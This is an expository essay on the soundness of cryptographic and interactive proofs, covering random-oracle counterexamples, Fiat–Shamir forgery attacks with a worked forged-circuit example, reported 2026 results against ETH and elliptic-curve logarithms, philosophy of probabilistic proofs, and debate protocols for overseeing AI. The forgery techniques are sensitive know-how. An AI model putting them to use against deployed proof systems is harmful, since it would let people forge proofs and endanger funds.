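A real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short public program that anyone can copy into another program, but nobody can write a program for a random oracle. The bounds in the last section don't cover an attacker who copies the hash function's code in this way, and since 1998 cryptographers have known of schemes that such an attacker breaks on the first attempt.

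### A signature scheme that no real hash function makes safe

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) describes a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. It starts from a scheme that is secure with a random oracle, so that only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, and adds one rule. Before signing a message m, the signer runs m as a program, with m itself as the input. If the output equals the hash of m, the signer publishes the secret key.

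With a random oracle, the rule is harmless. The attacker has to finish writing a program before it can learn the program's hash, and any change to the program gives a new, unrelated hash. With 256-bit hashes, each program it tries therefore has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing the right output. With a real hash function, the attacker sends that function's program as the message. The program outputs the hash of whatever it receives, so the signer publishes its key. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can send the new function's program instead.

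The rule must use m as the input, because with a fixed input such as 0, the attacker could query the oracle for the hash of 0 and write a program that prints it. Canetti and his co-authors also had to handle programs that run longer than the signer has time for, so they let the attacker attach a short proof of the program's output, made by Micali's method. Their counterexample to the random oracle model therefore uses a hash-based proof.

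The three authors disagreed about what follows from this and wrote separate conclusions. Goldreich would accept a proof in the random-oracle model as a preliminary check at most, while Halevi thought the model was still useful for engineering.

### The same trick against hashed questions

A similar rule defeats the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces the verifier's random questions with hashes. Suppose a protocol accepts either an honest answer to the verifier's question or evidence that the prover predicted the question. To show that it predicted the question, the prover commits to a program before the question arrives, then proves that the program outputs the question when run on the commitment.

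A live verifier draws its question at random after the prover has committed to a program that predicts it, so the prediction matches a 128-bit question with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. In the hashed version, the question is the hash of the commitment, so the prover can commit to the hash function's own program, which always predicts the question correctly when run on the commitment.

Barak had used this idea in 2001. Goldwasser and Kalai extended it in *On the (In)security of the Fiat–Shamir Paradigm* (2003) to three-message identification schemes, the kind for which Fiat and Shamir designed their method. They showed that some of these schemes are secure with a live verifier but insecure when hashed, whatever the hash function. In 2019, Bartusek, Bronfman, Holmgren, Ma and Rothblum came closer to the systems engineers build by constructing an interactive oracle proof for NP that becomes unsound after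 hashing, whichever hash functions the designer picks. They described the construction as contrived.

### The defence that the counterexamples are artificial

Koblitz and Menezes, in *The Random Oracle Model: A Twenty-Year Retrospective* (2015), argue that these results have little bearing on practice. They see no evidence that a protocol has a real weakness just because its security proof needs a random oracle. Every known counterexample contained a rule that its designers added to make it fail, and no engineer would build a signer that runs incoming messages as programs and sometimes publishes its key.

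They also argue that avoiding random oracles can make a protocol less secure. They give several examples of designers who changed a protocol so they could prove it secure without a random oracle, and in doing so introduced weaknesses the original did not have.

This is a good defence for signatures and encryption, and no deployed scheme has been broken by the 1998 trick. General-purpose proof systems are harder to defend because they must handle any program that other people write, including one that computes the proof system's own hash function.

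Designers often want recursive proofs, which show that somebody has checked another proof and let a blockchain compress thousands of proofs into one. Checking a proof involves hashing, so the calculation behind a recursive proof has to contain the hash function. The usual security proof replaces the hash function with a random oracle, which has no program to include, so that security proof doesn't apply to recursive use. The obvious remedy is a proof system for calculations that query the oracle, but *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) shows that no system of short proofs in the random oracle model can handle every such calculation.

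### A circuit that computes its own question

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published the first such attack on a standard protocol in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). It targets the hashed form of the layer-by-layer protocol for circuits, in the version where the prover commits to a hidden input. The first question in that protocol is a random point r at which the two parties compare the claimed outputs with the real ones.

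In the hashed version, r is the hash of the circuit's description, the claimed output and the commitment. A circuit with two outputs is enough to show how the attack works.

1. The circuit takes the hidden input and computes the commitment to it, just as the prover does.
2. It hashes this commitment with the other data, and so obtains r.
3. It outputs the pair (r, r − 1).

These two numbers are never both zero. The dishonest prover nevertheless claims that the output is (0, 0).

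The protocol represents the outputs by the polynomial that equals the first output at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. For the real outputs, this is

r(1 − X) + (r − 1)X = r − X,

and for the claimed outputs it is 0 everywhere. The two polynomials agree only at X = r, which is where the protocol compares them. Modulo 97 with r = 10, for example, the real outputs are 10 and 9, and the polynomial 10 − X is zero at 10. From there on the prover is defending a true claim, so it answers every later question honestly and passes.

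With a live verifier and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the comparison would miss this lie with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. In the hashed version the lie passes at the first attempt. Changing the hidden input still gives the prover a new question, but the circuit's real outputs change along with it. (Hashing the circuit's description doesn't prevent this either, because the prover can feed the description to the circuit as part of its input.)

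The attack works for every choice of hash function. Khovratovich and his co-authors also show that for any circuit C and any desired output y, there is a circuit C\* that computes exactly the same function as C, and for which they can produce an accepted proof that the output is y. Testing C\* on every possible input would reveal nothing wrong with it. In further versions of the attack, the circuit doesn't depend on the particular hash function, but these versions need either a very deep circuit or extra assumptions.

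The Koblitz–Menezes defence only partly survives this attack, which needs an artificial circuit but works against a standard protocol that researchers had studied widely and companies had used. The circuit is artificial because it computes the question that the verifier is about to ask, which an ordinary calculation such as a matrix product doesn't do. Nobody has shown how to forge a proof about a circuit that its author wrote in good faith. A verifier who chose the circuit can still reasonably rely on the defence, but one who accepts circuits from strangers can't, and on a blockchain anyone may be able to submit one.

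### Who was exposed, and what can be done

The attack applies to systems that replace the verifier's challenges in the layer-by-layer protocol with hashes and allow circuits that compute both the commitment and the hash. Expander, an open-source prover from the company Polyhedra, is one such system. The attack does not carry over directly to systems built on FRI, the proximity test that most hash-based proofs use. But those systems also lack a security proof with a real hash function, so the main evidence for their security is that no attack is known.

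A system can block the attack by using a hash function that takes more layers to compute than it allows in a circuit, but this conflicts with recursion, which needs the hash inside the circuit. Arnon and Yogev instead propose adding a new kind of proof-of-work to the Fiat–Shamir transformation. They model the known attacks in a setting where circuits may query the oracle, and prove that their version withstands every attack in that setting, so an attacker would need a technique that the setting doesn't capture.

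A designer can also build the hash function to suit the protocol. Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang proved in 2021 that suitable hash functions make the layer-by-layer protocol sound when the whole input is public, assuming certain lattice problems are hard. No comparable theorem covers short proofs about arbitrary programs with hidden inputs.

In late November 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers recommended the older hash function Keccak-256 as the basis for the network's move to hash-based cryptography, according to The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026). Switching to Keccak-256 would not by itself stop the 2025 attack, because a circuit can compute Keccak too, although doing so takes more computation than hash functions designed for circuits.

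Avoiding the hash stops the attack. A circuit cannot compute a live verifier's coin tosses before they happen, and a verifier that can rewind the prover doesn't need a hash-based commitment either.

### Leaving the claim out of the hash

Most forged proofs that auditors have warned about are possible simply because the programmer forgot to hash something that the prover can still change, often the claim itself.

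In the matrix check, the verifier tests a claimed product C at a random number r. If a programmer computes r by hashing A and B but leaves out C, a liar can choose C after learning r. In the earlier example, the product AB modulo 97 has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is 10, the liar can keep the first row and change the second to (33, 51). The false product passes because 33 + 10 × 51 and 43 + 10 × 50 are both 543. If the programmer had included C in the hash, changing C would have changed r.

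Leaving an item out of the hash breaks the protocol even with a perfect random oracle, so this mistake is not evidence for or against the random-oracle model. Hashing the missing item fixes it. That fix could not have prevented the 2025 attack, because the hash there already covered everything.

Leaving values out of the Fiat-Shamir hash is a common mistake. Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi found it in 2012 in Helios, an online voting system. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Miller, Wright and Grubbs, 2023) surveys open-source code and reports the mistake in 36 implementations of 12 proof systems. In one private blockchain protocol, it could have let an attacker create unlimited money. In 2025, Solana's developers had to patch the same mistake in a program for confidential token transfers.

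### The claim that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

Computational soundness also depends on how hard certain problems are, and in autumn 2026 several hardness assumptions came into doubt within weeks. The first concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables satisfies all of its conditions, each of which involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time O(2^(εn)).

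On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent eventually falls below εn for every constant ε, which contradicts ETH, but it falls extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is 1.06n for 256 variables, which is worse than trying every assignment. It reaches n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, while older 3-SAT algorithms already take only about 2^(0.39n) steps. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) accounts for the constants and estimates that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

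Brunner and colleagues point out that the new algorithms don't refute an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out only algorithms that save a fixed power, with an exponent such as n^0.99, which the new algorithms don't achieve.

OpenAI's proof comes with a version in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step. The Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does but still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Such a check leaves little room for error in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, told AFP that they are helping to organise an independent review with Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis (The Standard, *Shock, vindication,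 regret*, 2026).

In November, papers still differed on whether to treat ETH as refuted. Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false, whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the preprints "claim to refute" it. Guan and colleagues describe the results as still under review. The refutation will probably stand, given the Lean check.

### The claim about elliptic curves

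The second claim matters more for proof systems and has much less support. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points with a rule for adding them. Computing kG, the sum of k copies of a point G, is quick even if k has 256 bits. Recovering k from G and kG is the discrete logarithm problem. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (October 2026) still reported that the only known methods for elliptic curves in general were generic ones, which take about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve.

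On 28 October, Akshima, Kiltz and six colleagues posted the preprint *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm*. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo notes that the algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. Guan and colleagues describe the preprint as still under review and dependent on the ETH results, so an error in those results could invalidate it too.

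The failure of ETH would not be enough to give such an algorithm. A formula that describes the arithmetic on a 256-bit curve has far more than 256 variables, so the new 3-SAT algorithms would need more than the old method's 2¹²⁸ steps to solve it. "Subexponential" also describes only how the running time grows as curves get larger, so a subexponential algorithm may not be faster at 256 bits.

A further preprint, posted on 24 November, presented a deterministic subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms. It led to talk that ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme on elliptic curves, had been broken. Kanno discusses that claim in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?").

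On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

The agencies did not name the discoveries, and experts disagree about what the advisory implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the advisory lists most of them among the methods to look for but still allows larger curves and RSA as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and RSA, so the list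 would look the same without a new attack. Hurst's point weakens the inference considerably, though it doesn't explain why the companies' discoveries prompted a statement.

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation offered what he called speculative best guesses. One was that an attack could break an n-bit curve in 2^(n/3) steps, which would cut the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85.

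### What the claims mean for each kind of proof

Proof systems differ in how much they have to lose.

| Proof systems | What soundness rests on | If ETH is false | If 256-bit curve logarithms become feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth's short proofs; Plonk in its usual form | Elliptic curves with pairings | No direct effect | Provers can forge proofs |
| Bulletproofs; Halo 2 | Elliptic curves without pairings | No direct effect | Provers can forge proofs |
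| STARKs and other proofs compiled with hash trees | Hash functions | No direct effect | No effect |
| Sum-check and the layer-by-layer protocol with a live verifier and a known input | The verifier's coins | No effect | No effect |

Bulletproofs and Halo 2 use commitments that add up points on a curve. In the simplest case, the prover commits to two numbers a and b by sending the point aG + bH. If the prover can find the number t for which H = tG, then (a + t)G + (b − 1)H is the same point, and it can later claim that it committed to a + t and b − 1. The commitment then no longer binds the prover, which can choose values to suit each question after seeing it.

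Pairings let a verifier check products of hidden numbers. Systems that use them usually begin with a setup in which somebody picks a secret number s, publishes sG, s²G and so on, and destroys s. The prover commits to a polynomial F by sending F(s)G, so s serves as a random test point that no prover knows. Anyone who computes the discrete logarithm of sG learns s and can then find false polynomials that agree with the true ones at that point. That one computation breaks every proof that relies on the same setup.

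Pairings also give attackers a second method, which is to translate the problem on the curve into one about ordinary finite fields, where subexponential algorithms have existed for decades. CryptoPotato's *Zcash Developers Map Out Response to Possible Cryptographic Breakthrough* reports on Sapling, an older part of the Zcash currency whose proofs use pairings. A break would let attackers forge Sapling proofs, putting about 400,000 coins at risk. The developers estimate that breaking Sapling's curve would still cost $1 trillion or more even if the finite-field attack improved a billionfold. That estimate doesn't cover a new attack on the curve itself.

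Proofs that rely only on hashes don't use an elliptic curve that could be broken, and the failure of ETH gives no practical way to invert a hash. A formula describing a hash function can easily have 30,000 variables. With the hidden constant set to 1, the new bound for a formula of that size is about 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying inputs one by one finds a match for a given 256-bit hash in about 2²⁵⁶. The theorems in the random oracle model would hold even if 3-SAT were easy, but real hash functions would no longer be collision-resistant. If 3-SAT had a fast algorithm in practice, a prover could write "these two inputs have the same hash" as a formula and solve it.

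An interactive proof has statistical soundness if the verifier chooses its random challenges during the exchange and the protocol uses no commitments, so it would remain sound even if real hash functions failed to behave like random oracles. Guan and colleagues cite the October preprints as one reason to prefer such proofs for checking AI systems, where the party that runs the model can question it directly.

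## What an accepted proof entitles the verifier to believe

The soundness error ε is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes. The probability that a claim is false, given that it has passed, also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

### From the soundness error to a degree of belief

Suppose that only one in a hundred of the claims a verifier receives is true, and that the soundness error ε is 0.001. Of 100,000 such claims, 1,000 are true, and honest provers get all of them accepted. The other 99,000 are false, and up to 99 of those pass. If 99 pass, the verifier accepts 1,099 claims in total, and acceptance raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 91%. The remaining 9% chance that an accepted claim is false is 90 times as large as ε.

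In general, let p be the probability that the verifier gave the claim beforehand, and c the probability that a true claim passes. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr[true | accepted] ≥ pc / (pc + (1 − p)ε).

Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by at least c/ε. In the example, it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 1,000 to 99. If honest provers succeeded only half the time, the odds would become 500 to 99, a probability of about 83%.

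Two graphs either are isomorphic or aren't, so these probabilities measure the verifier's uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't handle this uncertainty well, because it requires a rational person to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of the premises that imply it. Anyone sure of the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be sure of every theorem. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, discusses two ways to fix this and doubts that either is final, but argues that we need some notion of probability like this to describe what mathematicians believe about unproved statements.

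With ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ and the same prior of 1%, the chance that an accepted claim is false falls to about one in 11 billion. Other sources of error now matter far more. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the verifier's program has a bug that lets this prover pass with a false claim, the probability that the accepted claim is true is only about 99%. Checking the program again might change that figure, but lowering ε further to 2⁻¹²⁸ would not.

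The verifier's confidence also depends on the assumptions behind the protocol. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that the secrecy of the coin in the graph protocol is a physical assumption. Without other evidence, the verifier can be no surer of the claim than of that assumption.

### Many false claims and one success

The bound ε applies to each false claim separately. A prover who submits N false claims, each checked with fresh coins, may get at least one of them accepted with probability as high as

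1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

which is roughly Nε while Nε is small. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 false claims, this is 63%.

A verifier who has just rejected 999 claims from the same prover will give the next one a much lower prior, but someone who hears only about the success has no such warning. Suppose this listener thinks there is a 1% chance that the prover had a true claim, and that otherwise it tried 1,000 false ones and reported one that passed, if any did. The prover is certain to have a success to report in the first case and has a 63% chance of one in the second, so the report raises the listener's estimate only from 1% to 1.6%.

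A listener who doesn't know the number of attempts can still be safe if ε is small enough. With ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the chance that even one of a million false claims is accepted is less than one in a million.

### Fallis's case for probabilistic proofs

Philosophers of mathematics have argued since the 1990s about whether evidence of this kind can establish a theorem. Their main example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number n is prime. It picks k random numbers below n and checks whether any is a "witness", a number with a property that shows n is composite (not prime). A prime has no witnesses, while at least three quarters of the numbers below a composite n are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is 2⁻⁴⁰ for k = 20.

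For encryption, mathematicians are willing to use numbers that have passed this test, but they don't accept the test as a proof. Trial division, which divides n by every whole number from 2 up to the square root of n, counts as a proof, but it could take about 10⁵⁰ divisions for a 100-digit number.

Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looks for an aim connected with knowledge that would explain the refusal. He argues roughly as follows.

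1. A good epistemic reason to reject all probabilistic proofs would have to be some benefit that every accepted kind of proof provides and no probabilistic proof does.
2. None of the benefits that people have proposed fits this description in a satisfying way.
3. So there may be no good epistemic reason for the refusal.

He defends the second premise by considering each benefit in turn. Reliability doesn't favour deductive proof, because trial division on a large number takes so many steps that a slip is more likely than a run of unlucky draws in the Miller–Rabin test. Nor does the ability to correct mistakes later. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, whereas anyone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can draw more numbers.

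Unlike a probabilistic proof, a deductive proof has the benefit of guaranteeing its conclusion as long as nobody makes a mistake. Fallis finds this unsatisfying because people do make mistakes, so they never have that guarantee. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a mailing list post, Fallis was inclined to think that results confirmed by probabilistic proofs belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

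In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami objects to accepting such proofs as a source of knowledge. If someone knew from the test that n is prime, she could deduce that none of the numbers below n that she never tried is a witness. But she has only probabilistic evidence about each of those numbers, like the holder of a lottery ticket before the draw. Most epistemologists deny that the holder knows the ticket will lose, however long the odds. Hamami concludes that the person who ran the test knows only that n is very probably prime.

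Hamami's argument also applies to Freivalds' check of a matrix product. A verifier who knew that C = AB would also know that no untried value of r would expose an error. But Hamami limits the argument to knowledge and allows that a person may rationally accept or justifiably believe the result. Either is nearly as useful as knowledge to a verifier who only has to decide whether to act on a claim.

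### Easwaran's reply

Easwaran accepts everything Fallis says about the other benefits and proposes a new one, transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting anyone's account of where they came from. He suggests that mathematicians value transferability because it frees them from relying on each other's word, and because arguments that stay open to everyone let the community find old mistakes.

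A published run of the Miller–Rabin test fails this condition. Take 91, which is 7 × 13. A number b is a witness that 91 is composite unless b⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 1 or 90 when divided by 91, and 72 of the 90 numbers below 91 are witnesses. An author could still publish the list 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22, and a reader who checked all six would find no witness. Six numbers drawn at random have only a 1 in 15,625 chance of including no witness, but the reader can't tell from the list how the author chose it.

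The author might instead take her numbers from a fixed public source, such as the digits of π. Easwaran replies that she can then choose n to suit those numbers. If her theorem needs only one prime from some large set, she can search the set for a composite number that passes.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, answers that the author's list of random numbers doesn't matter. The author only has to write that 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1 is prime, because readers can confirm it by running the test with their own numbers. The numbers she drew belong to the history of the result, like a remark that she first proved a lemma in another way. Easwaran had anticipated this suggestion and objected that these readers would go through different steps, so the author would not be giving them the same proof. Jackson points out that readers of ordinary proofs also go through different steps. To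 check that 3/10 < 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. A definition of transferability that lets readers reason for themselves but forbids them to draw random numbers assumes from the start that deduction is better.

D'Alessandro raises a different problem in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, which is that mathematicians accept some proofs containing real mistakes, provided other experts could correct them without much new mathematics. The steps as written wouldn't convince a careful reader, so D'Alessandro proposes a weaker standard, which he calls corrigibility.

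Jackson seems right about prime numbers, since any reader with a computer can repeat the test in moments. Easwaran is right that checking a text is different from repeating an experiment, which matters when a reader can't repeat the experiment.

### Why the record of a conversation convinces nobody else

A reader cannot repeat an interactive proof without the prover. If the prover is unavailable or unwilling, the reader has only a record of the prover's exchange with another verifier, which may provide no evidence for the claim.

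In the protocol for showing that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover sends a renumbered graph H and must then match it to the graph that the verifier's coin picks. Someone who knows of no isomorphism can forge a record of this conversation with the trick that broke the hashed version. The forger guesses the coin toss, renumbers the graph it should pick, and then tosses the coin, trying again after each wrong guess and leaving the failed attempts out of the record. The forged record passes every check even if the graphs aren't isomorphic, and if they are, nobody can tell it from a real one. The real verifier had good reason to be convinced because it received H before tossing the coin, but the written record doesn't show that order.

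Cryptographers call such a forger a simulator and use it to define zero knowledge. A protocol is zero knowledge if, for every true claim and every strategy the verifier might follow, an efficient program without access to the prover can produce what the verifier would have obtained from the conversation. In the graph example, a verifier might pick the graph by some rule based on H instead of by flipping a coin. The forgery still works, because the verifier can't infer the forger's guess from H when the graphs are isomorphic.

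In *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model*, Pass explains that "knowledge" here means the ability to perform a task. The verifier gains a justified belief but no new ability, including the ability to convince others. Like the person who runs a Miller–Rabin test in Easwaran's dispute, the verifier can rely on the coins because it tossed them.

Protocols that aren't zero knowledge have a similar weakness if a forger can choose the questions first. For instance, a reader of a sum-check record has to trust that the verifier chose each random point only after seeing the prover's polynomial.

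Vaudenay (2009) shows that a verifier with tamper-proof hardware can defeat protocols designed to leave no evidence behind. If a sealed device chooses the questions and signs the conversation, the record can convince anyone who trusts the device, even if they don't trust the verifier. Voters could use such devices to sell their votes by proving to buyers how they had voted.

### How far hashing makes a proof transferable

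The Fiat–Shamir transformation puts the missing order into the record by taking the verifier's coins from a hash of the graphs, so the graphs must exist before the coins. If the isomorphism protocol runs 128 rounds in parallel, guessing the coins first and building graphs to match no longer works in practice. Readers can recompute the hash themselves, so they needn't trust what the author says about her coins.

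Pass points out that a person who receives a hashed proof of something she couldn't have proved herself gains a new ability, because she can forward the proof to somebody else. The protocol can still be zero knowledge under the usual definition for the random oracle model, because that definition lets the simulator choose the oracle's answers. The simulator picks the coins and the graphs together, then sets the graphs' hash to be those coins. Nobody can do this with a real hash function that is already public. Pass also shows that two rounds of communication are enough to keep such arguments deniable in this model, and that one round is not enough, at least with the standard kind of simulator.

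Hashing also weakens Easwaran's objection to public lists of random numbers. Suppose an author hashes n, the number being tested, to get 64 numbers for the Miller–Rabin test. Each n then has its own list, and if the hash function behaves like a random oracle, a composite number passes with probability at most 4⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻¹²⁸. An author who searched through 2⁶⁰ composite numbers would have at most a 2⁻⁶⁸ chance of finding one that passes. Easwaran concluded that no public list could suffice, but this one does if readers accept a limit on the author's computing power and an assumption about the hash function.

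Whether that makes the proof transferable depends on who reads it. Easwaran allows a proof to leave gaps as long as the relevant experts can see them and still be convinced, and he accepts that this may vary between communities. Most cryptographers would believe a well-designed hashed proof on sight. A number theorist could reasonably refuse, because nobody has proved that the hash function is good enough. The readers also share a risk that they wouldn't share if each tossed her own coins, because if somebody breaks the hash function, they all lose their reason to believe the proofs that used it.

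### Correct calculations from forged data

Suppose a laboratory commits to 1,000 temperature readings and proves that their average is 7.3 degrees. If it made up the readings but averaged them correctly, the verifier accepts with probability 1. Soundness still holds, because the claim was about the average of the committed numbers and was true. The laboratory didn't have to contradict anything the verifier held, so it didn't need the verifier to ask lucky questions or have to search at length for favorable hashes.

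Acceptance does not help the verifier tell an honest laboratory from a careful forger, because both are certain to pass. By Bayes' rule, a verifier who was 95% confident beforehand that the temperature readings were genuine is still 95% confident afterwards.

Ordinary proofs have the same limit. Fallis notes that a deductive proof ensures only that its conclusion follows from other claims, such as the axioms. But axioms are public and mathematicians can argue about them, whereas the readings come from the party the verifier doesn't trust. Easwaran observes that readers of experimental science always depend on the author's word that the experiment took place, and scientists make up for this by describing their methods so that others can repeat the work.

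To catch the forger, the verifier needs evidence about the readings that the forger doesn't control, such as a log kept by the thermometer itself. Spot checks against this log are much weaker than spot checks of a coded proof string. If the laboratory changed one reading in 1,000, comparing forty readings with the log finds the change only 4% of the time. An error-correcting code doesn't help, because it spreads out violations of a rule, and the false readings break no rule. They encode to a string as valid as the one for the true readings.

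### Knowing that a claim holds and knowing why

Aaronson distinguishes three notions of proof. The first is an explanation that gives any competent mathematician certainty and, ideally, understanding. The second is a sequence of symbols that follows the rules of a formal system from axioms to conclusion. The third, added by theoretical computer scientists, is any computational process that can end in a certain way if and only if the statement is true. He thinks philosophers have paid this third notion much less attention than it deserves.

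An interactive proof of the third kind can convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything about why. In the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs, the prover tells an honest verifier only which graph the verifier picked in each round, which it already knew. The verifier ends up almost certain that the graphs are not isomorphic without learning any difference between them.

An interactive proof can convince a verifier that two graphs differ without showing why, and for small graphs the missing reason is easy to see. The four-point star differs from the four-point row because the star has a point with three lines and the row has none. For the same reason, the row differs from every other graph with such a point. A verifier who had only played twenty rounds with the prover wouldn't know this, and would have to play again for each new graph.

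Aaronson gives a grander example. Suppose you had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and feared that other experts would steal the credit. You could write the proof in a formal language, turn it into an instance of an NP problem, and use the zero-knowledge protocol that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson designed for such problems. You would publish encrypted pieces of a scrambled version and decrypt the few that the experts asked to see. After enough rounds, they would be statistically certain that you had a proof, and they would have learnt nothing about it except an upper bound on its length. (The secrecy of the rest depends on the encryption.)

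Fallis would say that this lack of understanding is no reason to reject the result, since trial division counts as a proof that a number is prime even though it doesn't explain why. That is a fair answer if the only question is whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians also want a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for the methods it would contain, and the experts in Aaronson's story still wouldn't have those methods.

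## Claims that depend on human judgement, and debate between two provers

The proofs so far concern calculations whose steps both parties can write down. Other claims, such as whether a contract protects the buyer or a study has a serious flaw, depend on a competent person's judgement, which nobody can write as a formula. With a single prover, checking such a claim can require asking that person almost as many questions as working out the answer from scratch. Adding a second prover who argues the opposite side can reduce this to one question, provided that one of the two provers is honest.

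### A contract review as a computation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can determine whether it is. Paying experts to read a whole contract is far too expensive to produce a single training example.

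They treat such a review as a program M that can query an outside oracle O. For a contract of 1,000 clauses, M might send O each clause with the definitions it relies on, get back a yes or no on whether a careful lawyer would accept it, and output 1 if every answer is yes.

The prover and the verifier use the oracle differently. The prover is a model that has learnt a great deal about human judgement, so it predicts what the lawyer would say. The verifier asks real people, so the number of questions it asks should be kept low.

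### Where the polynomials break down

At the end of a sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point such as (5, 3, 2). If the formula uses O, the verifier also needs a value of O at such a point. But O answers only real questions, which a computer encodes as strings of 0s and 1s. The point (5, 3, 2) doesn't encode a clause, so a lawyer can't judge whether it is acceptable.

If the verifier extended O's answers to a polynomial, as the layer-by-layer protocol does with the values of gates, it would have to ask O every question to compute the polynomial's value at a random point. For questions of 20 bits, that value is a weighted sum of all 1,048,576 answers, and in a large field the weights are almost never zero. If the verifier asked the prover for the value instead, it would have nothing to check the reply against.

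In 1994, Chang and six colleagues proved that no protocol avoids the problem in general. When both parties can consult a random oracle, IP = PSPACE is false with probability 1 over the choice of oracle, so some problems that a computer with access to the oracle could solve using little memory have no interactive proof. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors add that the PCP theorem can also fail when computations can consult a black box.

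### Why human judgement calls for proofs that relativize

A result relativizes if its guarantee still holds when both parties can consult any outside oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute as claiming that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize".

The argument starts from the fact that a verifier can find out what people want only by asking them. Nobody has a circuit that computes a lawyer's judgement, for example, or can evaluate that judgement at a point of a finite field. A protocol that has access only to the lawyer's answers must work whatever those answers are.

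Requiring a protocol to relativize is a good default, but it is stricter than necessary. A lawyer's answers are not arbitrary, so a protocol could exploit their patterns. Claims with a complete formal specification, such as that a program sorts its input, don't need a human oracle. Relativizing is also not enough for safety, because an oracle that both parties can consult doesn't model information that the machine has and people don't.

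### Why one prover cannot spare the verifier the questions

Suppose O answers N yes-or-no questions and M outputs whether the number of yeses is even, so changing any one answer flips the output. Suppose also that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and that the verifier asks O at most q of the N questions.

Take a set of answers with an even number of yeses and change one answer at random. The claim "the number is even" is now false. A dishonest prover can behave just as the honest prover would have done before the change. The verifier has the same conversation as before unless it asks O about the changed answer, which happens with probability at most q/N. The soundness error therefore satisfies

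ε ≥ 1 − q/N.

With N = 1,000 and 40 questions, a false claim can pass 96% of the time. To bring ε down to 1/3, the verifier has to ask at least 667 questions. Extra rounds and longer proofs don't help, because everything the prover sends stays the same. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, because this false claim takes no more computation than a true one.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove the general theorem in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. For some t-step computations that consult a random oracle, no protocol lets the verifier's number of questions to the oracle grow more slowly than t, which is the number it would need to redo the computation. This holds even if the protocol is interactive and only computationally sound. A second theorem covers claims that some hidden input passes a t-step check. The prover can always send the input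 in full, and in general no protocol lets the length of its messages grow more slowly than t.

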